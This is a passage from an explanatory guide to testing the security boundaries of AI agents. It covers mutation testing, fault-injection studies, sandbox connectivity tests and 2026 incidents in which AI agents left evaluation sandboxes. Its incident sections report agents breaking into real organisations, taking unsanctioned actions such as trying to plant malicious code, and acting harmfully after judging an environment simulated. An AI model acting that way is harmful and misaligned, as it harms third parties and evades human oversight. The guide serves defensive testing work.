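In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) designs mutants to contain particular mistakes. One AI agent writes tests from a specification, and another edits the product agent's prompt until the tests pass. A third agent, which does not see the tests, then rewrites the finished prompt to introduce a named fault. One such fault, SKIP_AUTH_GATE, lets a customer-service agent take actions such as cancelling an order without verifying the customer's identity.

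An agent may behave the same way after its prompt is edited, so Rehan's system runs an activation probe before the tests. The probe is a separate case designed to provoke the new fault. If an unverified customer asks for a cancellation and the altered agent still requires verification, the mutant hasn't activated. If it hasn't activated after five attempts, the system excludes the fault from the mutation score. The probe serves the same purpose as the fourth run of the basic method.

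About 87 percent of the intended faults activated. The tests caught SKIP_AUTH_GATE in the original agent and again after the agent's specification changed. They missed two other faults in the original versions of the agents. One made a data analyst agent invent numbers, and the other let an on-call assistant skip the runbook, its list of approved procedures.

Rehan warns that leaving out the faults that didn't activate may make the tests look better than they are. A different probe might activate some of those faults. For others, another instruction or the model's training may have kept the agent safe, much as file permissions can hide a broken path check. The mutants also aren't strictly one-factor, because an agent that rewrites a prompt to fit a new intention may change other wording. The agent that wrote the tests tended to avoid truly hostile or profane messages because of its safety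 training, so people still have to write some of those.

For tests of private data or identity checks, Rehan recommends 50 runs with no failures. By the calculation above, that result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent. Rehan didn't do these repeated runs in the study.

### Averages that hide a missing check

A suite of agent tests usually produces a single pass rate, which can hide a serious defect. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects, one at a time, in an airline's customer-service agent. A language model had generated 90 test scenarios from the airline's policy, three for each of 30 requirements. Yadav counted a defect as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten points and the 95 percent interval for the drop excluded zero. The generated suite detected one of the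 seven defects, and a suite of 50 handwritten tasks detected none.

Much of this happens because a defect can affect only the scenarios that reach it. Suppose someone removes an identity check that only four of the 90 scenarios depend on. Even if all four passed before and fail now, the pass rate drops by only 4/90, or 4.4 percentage points. More generally, if b of the N scenarios reach the defect and passed before, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most b/N. A tester can calculate this limit before planting the defect. If the limit is below the detection threshold, the drop can cross the threshold only if random variation adds to it or the defect affects scenarios the tester didn't expect.

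Yadav's clearest example is the removal of the tool that cancels reservations. Three handwritten tasks that needed the tool had passed before the removal, and all three failed after it. But the number of passes in the whole suite rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 with the broken agent, because other tasks happened to go better that time. Single runs were unreliable even for the affected tasks. When Yadav ran the unmodified agent three more times on each of the seven tasks that involved the tool, it passed only 3 of the 21 runs, all on one task, so two of its three original passes had been lucky.

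One of the seven defects, which changed "cannot" to "can" in the airline's policy, was close to a security fault. Only three of the generated scenarios involved that rule, and none of their results changed. With so few scenarios, each run once, it is unclear whether the agent kept obeying the old rule or never had a reason to break it.

Another defect made the agent transfer every customer to a human. Automatic checks of the final state of the airline's records barely detected this, because doing nothing often leaves the records exactly as they should be. When a language model graded the conversations, the pass rate fell by 22 points. Tests of whether an agent refuses forbidden tasks have the same weakness unless they also include permitted tasks.

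The remedy is to score each check using only the scenarios that reach it. The generated suite's pass rate fell by 67 points on the scenarios that named the removed tool. A security team could go further and leave its refusal tests out of the average, since 89 good results don't make up for one in which a stranger cancelled a customer's booking.

### Restrictions between agents

In a multi-agent workflow, agents with different permissions share the work. An airline might let its booking agent change seats but forbid the agent that answers general questions from doing so. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) used fourteen operators to make 1,084 mutants of ten such workflows. The operators change which tools an agent may use, which agents it can hand a customer to, and what its instructions contain. A mutant counts as a safety kill if an agent successfully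 makes a tool call that the original workflow forbids. Only two of the fourteen operators produced safety kills.

| Change to the workflow | Mutants | Mutants with a safety kill |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a restriction into a permission | 126 | 116 |
| Redirect a permission to another tool | 157 | 61 |
| Remove a restriction without adding a permission | 126 | 0 |

None of the 126 mutants let a forbidden call through, which is another case of overlapping protection. An agent also needed a positive permission to use a tool, so removing the restriction alone did not give it access. Kahani and Bagherzadeh call the removed restriction the hardest fault for ordinary test suites to detect, because those suites noticed a change in behaviour in only 19 to 28 percent of the cases where one was visible. For a security boundary, that low detection rate is less worrying than it sounds, because the mutants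 the suites missed allowed no forbidden calls.

The 177 safety kills are more important. A suite modelled on a developer's quick checks caught 56 percent of them, one modelled on task benchmarks caught 50 percent, and a small random suite caught 40 percent. These suites seldom asked an agent to do anything forbidden, so they caught a fault only when an agent happened to use the extra power it gave. A fourth suite, with a request aimed at every restriction, necessarily caught all 177, because they are exactly the mutants that such requests exposed. Real teams' tests probably miss faults for the same reason as the first three suites, but the percentages may differ, because those suites were simple imitations of common practice and all the agents used a single model.

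Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and took a majority vote. This is a sensible way to check whether an agent's usual route has changed, but it can hide a breach. If an agent makes a forbidden call in 30 percent of its runs, at least two of three runs will contain one only about 22 percent of the time. A security test should count every forbidden call, because a single one shows that the boundary is open.

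### Why a trained refusal is harder to remove

A tester can delete the path check's refusal without changing the rest of the server. A tester usually can't remove a model's refusal this way, because it comes from training, which adjusts many internal values that also affect how the model reads, plans and uses tools. Every substitute for removing the refusal changes something else as well.

If researchers delete an instruction such as "never reveal salaries", the model may still refuse because of its training. Ordering the agent to obey injected text, as Zingrillo and colleagues did, adds an influence instead of removing one. Switching to a model that refuses less also changes the agent's abilities, so an attack may fail because the new model isn't capable enough to carry it out. Researchers can retrain a model to refuse less or alter its internal activity as it runs, but they can't be sure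 that the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Testing the model on permitted tasks will reveal severe damage but could easily miss smaller changes.

When an agent doesn't carry out an attack, it isn't always clear that there was a refusal to remove. The judging scheme in *ASPI* (2026) separates agents that recognise an attack and refuse it from agents that ignore it. An agent that ignored an instruction at the bottom of a long document may follow the same instruction when it appears at the top.

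GPT was exposed to the injections 141 times and never attempted the attack, which is evidence that it was safe against those injections on those tasks. But Liu could not disable whatever kept the model safe and watch the attack succeed, as he could with the grant check. If the provider replaces the model, the runs have to be repeated, while the scripted tests remain valid as long as the guard's code and permissions stay the same.

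## Does a result on a test copy hold for the deployed boundary?

Testers usually work on a copy of a guard, and a guard's code and permissions change often. Removing the path check from a copy of the document server shows what the check does on that copy. The live server, which handles visitors' requests, has its own settings, accounts, network routes and software versions, so the result holds there only if the two servers match in everything that affects the outcome. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments had been open to the internet for months, although everyone involved believed they were sealed.

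### How a copy and the live system drift apart

On the document server, drift could happen in several ways:

- During an outage, an administrator shares the parent folder on the live server and forgets to change it back. The copy uses the original settings and keeps passing.
- The live server runs under an account that can read every folder, while the copy's account can read only the public one.
- The live server can reach the payroll department's machine over the network, and the copy can't.
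- An upgrade changes how a library resolves `..`, and the live server gets the upgrade on a different day.
- The copy has no salaries file.
- A test runs on the developer's laptop, but the build server skips it without warning, as happened to Hill.
- The copy talks to a simulated login service that rejects expired passwords, and the real service accepts them for another hour.

A hash of the code would reveal only some of the differences between the test copy and the live system. The tester also needs to record the copy's settings, account, versions and reachable network addresses, and compare them with the live system's whenever either system changes.

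### WebAgents and simulated services

*WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such a comparison automatically. A publisher distributes an agent as a signed package, and the user's runtime decides which models, tools and data the agent may use. The runtime records the user's choices in a plan, together with a hash of the package. Just before the agent starts, the runtime checks the package, permissions and tools against the plan again, and it refuses to run the agent if anything no longer matches.

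To test the runtime, Fenoglio and colleagues tried to break its rules in 716 ways and ran 295 matching harmless cases. The intact runtime refused every violation and accepted every harmless case. They then repeated all the cases with each of eight components switched off in turn.

| Rules that the violations broke | Violations | Still refused with the matching component off |
|---|---|---|
| Package is intact and well formed | 191 | 48.7% |
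| User trusts the publisher | 14 | 14.3% |
| User has given permission | 34 | 47.1% |
| Model and tools meet the requirements | 85 | 76.5% |
| Nothing has changed since the plan | 55 | 30.9% |
| Agent uses only approved models and tools | 80 | 30.0% |
| Results have the right form and agree with each other | 196 | 17.9% |
| Agent stays within its budget | 61 | 18.0% |

Removing any one component let some violations through, while other checks still stopped the rest. Besides detecting changes, the final comparison with the plan caught permission violations. Without it, the runtime missed 16 of the 34, which involved consent that didn't match the plan or was about to expire.

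The researchers checked the reason for each refusal unusually strictly. For each violation, they specified in advance the stage at which the runtime should refuse, the responsible component and the error code. All 716 refusals came at the expected stage, 710 came from the expected component, and 704 had the expected code. The mismatches came from six cases in which the runtime reported an unsuitable version as an invalid package, and six in which a different check acted before the publisher check. None of the mismatches let a violation through, but a tester who counted only refusals would have missed them.

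The tests used simulated versions of the models, outside services, network name lookup and PDF reader. Fenoglio and colleagues state that the suite tests the logic of the runtime's rules, not isolation by the operating system or the behaviour of live services. If the runtime refuses a tool that the user didn't approve, that is evidence about the runtime's decision, but not about which files an approved tool can open once it's running.

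Earlier versions of their own packages passed the simulated tests and then failed with a real model on a local machine. The runtime reserved more tokens than the packages' budgets allowed, and the model needed more time than the deadlines set for faster hosted models. These failures stopped legitimate work, so they were easier to notice than a real service that accepts something its simulated version refuses.

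### Environments that everyone believed were sealed

AI laboratories measure a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The network around that machine is a security boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during such exercises and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

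The evaluation environments had open internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner that supplied them, knew this. Anthropic had assumed there was no access and told the models so in its prompts. It attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

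A single attempt to contact an outside address from inside the environment would probably have revealed the problem, because the connection would have succeeded when it should have failed. The test wouldn't have required any skill at attacks, since the models didn't need to break any barrier.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in early April, that set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those in partners' environments, where Anthropic relied largely on how those environments were configured.

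The first search for incidents had a similar gap. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, with the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. The known incidents were a useful positive control because finding them again showed that the wider search could detect such incidents.

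The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own.

### Which incidents a connection test would have exposed

The other incidents of that summer look similar in the news, but a connection test wouldn't have found all of them.

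| Incidents | What the testers assumed | What was true | Would trying an outside address have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from January | No internet access | An open route | Yes |
| OpenAI, July | A sealed environment | No open route, but an unknown flaw in the software around it | No |
| OpenAI, September | No internet access during training | A gap caused by misconfigured name lookup | Only if the test tried that route |
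| UK AI Security Institute, July | Internet access, used only for the task | Internet access, as intended | No |

In OpenAI's July incident, an ordinary connection from inside would have failed, as it should, and finding the flaw required an attacker who could adapt. The September incident falls between that kind of flaw and the kind a simple connection test would catch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes it to a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. If the test had only tried to open a web page, the environment might well have passed as sealed.

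The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of an exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. The virtual machines around the agents kept them out of AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI hadn't put fine-grained limits on what the agents could do with their internet access.

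This protection was missing, like the thirteenth check that nobody wrote. If AISI had started from the requirement that agents must not write to strangers' projects, it could have tested this by sending a harmless message to its own account on the same website. The message would have gone through on the intact system, exposing the problem without any mutant.

AISI acknowledged that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An environment that was safe when tested with a weaker agent can therefore become unsafe with a stronger one, even if the environment itself hasn't changed.

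### What changed afterwards

Anthropic now expects testing partners to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to first have the model try to escape the sandbox, without internet access and under close supervision. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must work out whether they can reliably stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

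Anthropic also changed how prompts should describe a boundary. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody opens a route by mistake, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Both Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution within its permitted scope, which amounts to a permitted-use test for the exercise. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this made unsanctioned actions more likely but doesn't fully explain them, since some agents also took such actions with correct instructions.

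AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber exercises and will require a justification for internet access. OpenAI temporarily stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists stronger isolation, tighter network limits and continuous security testing among OpenAI's later measures. OpenAI kept many jobs paused until it could move them to environments that met the new requirements.

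All three organisations also expanded real-time monitoring. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The replay used an incident that OpenAI already knew about, so the September case is better evidence. In that case, the system flagged a new breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

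Results from a copy are harder to apply to the real world when the test is of a model, because the model may act differently if it believes the environment is simulated. Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, where Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A recording server can show whether a connection arrives, but no comparably simple test shows how a model would behave if it had good reason to believe that its target was real.

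### Testing a live boundary safely

For a network boundary, a tester can use a small server outside the environment that does nothing except record the messages it receives. The test takes five steps:

1. From inside the live environment, using the same account and container as the agent, send the server a message containing a random number. It must not arrive.
2. From the same place, contact a permitted address, such as the one through which the agent reaches its language model. This must succeed.
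3. From an ordinary machine outside, send the server another number. This one must arrive.
4. Build an isolated replica of the environment, without an agent or real data, and repeat the first two steps there. The results should match the live ones.
5. In the replica, add one temporary rule that allows traffic to the recording server, and send the message again. It must now arrive.

Without the third step, the tester could mistake a switched-off server for a perfect boundary. The fifth step is the negative control, because it shows that the message could have left the environment if the network rule had allowed it. The replica may still lack a firewall that protects the live environment, so the tester should also compare the logs to see what blocked the message in each. The temporary rule should expire automatically in case the tester forgets to remove it.

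The tester should repeat this for every kind of route, including name lookup and any internal service that fetches things from outside. The first three steps are quick enough to run before every evaluation, and the environment can be set not to start if one fails. CoSAI (2026), an AI security industry group, recommends such automatic checks on outgoing connections and file limits before any agent runs.

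A live test of the document server can work like the four-run example, with a scheduled program requesting the handbook and a dummy file from the private folder. The dummy must have the same permissions as the real salaries file. If the server's account can read the salaries but not the dummy, the test will keep passing after the path check breaks.

Testing a virus scanner with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus, resembles part of this method. A scanner that doesn't react to the file is probably switched off or isn't receiving files, but a reaction doesn't show whether the scanner can recognise new malware.

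The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies that separate their card systems from the rest of their network to test the separation at least once a year. With yearly tests, a route opened at a random time will stay open for six months on average, even if the next test is certain to find it.

In security chaos engineering, a team introduces a fault into a running system, for example by opening a port that should be closed, to see whether other defences react. This tests the real settings and the people who answer alarms, which a replica can't fully reproduce. But the live system is less secure until somebody removes the fault, so if only one check protects something valuable, it is better to remove that check on a replica.

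Other tools explore a boundary without a prepared list of requests. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* introduces a program that runs inside an AI agent's sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it can reach. Somebody still has to compare the report with what the sandbox should allow. A short report could mean that the sandbox blocks most access or that the probe searched poorly, and ControlPlane warns that the faster mode skips folders and may miss things. Running the same probe outside the sandbox would help distinguish the two, because it should find much more there. The tool doesn't yet protect against an agent that alters the report.

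### Switches that disable a check

An option to switch off each check in a program would let testers make every mutant without editing code and test exactly the version that customers use, but it would also create a way around the boundary. An attacker may find the option, or an administrator may turn it on to investigate a fault and leave it on. A copied settings file can also carry it from the test machine to the live one.

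Like Liu, Fenoglio and colleagues avoided this by patching isolated copies of the source code. They also used policy switches that the production version doesn't expose, and each test process confirmed which version it was running. Patching copies takes a little more work for each mutant, but that seems worthwhile for a boundary that matters.

The 2026 evaluations relied on a switch of this kind. Laboratories normally release their models with classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and actions, but turn them off to measure what a model can do. The models in the Anthropic and AISI incidents ran with the classifiers off. Anthropic later found that a released model's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. Turning them off was reasonable for the measurement, but it left the network as the main barrier, and the network was open. Anthropic is now building controls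 to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

If a program must have such an option, its live version should fail to start while the option is on. The tester can check this in a replica by turning the option on and trying to start the live version. If it starts, the tester can send the forbidden request to see whether the option also disabled the check.

### Containment in OpenAI's safety cases

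A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed them for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review the case before training, any of whom could veto it. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time.

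The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes a recommendation to repeatedly attack the sandbox, the research infrastructure around it and the outer network, and to close any gaps. The attackers would be versions of the model saved during advanced training runs, subject to a safety analysis. OpenAI also wants tests of every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages. This is sensible because a permitted service can provide a route out even when the sandbox works correctly.

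The proposal doesn't cover models in use inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspirational "north star" that it is still building towards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for its advanced models. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also no longer relies on sandboxing alone and monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

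This kind of evidence can become outdated, so a safety case should name the exact configuration and models used in the tests, and a change to either should trigger new tests. The automatic pause also needs a live test, which could be a harmless false alarm that everyone on duty has orders to ignore. When a model fails to escape, the testers should check that it can find a known opening planted in a replica, as with the hired attackers and the document server.
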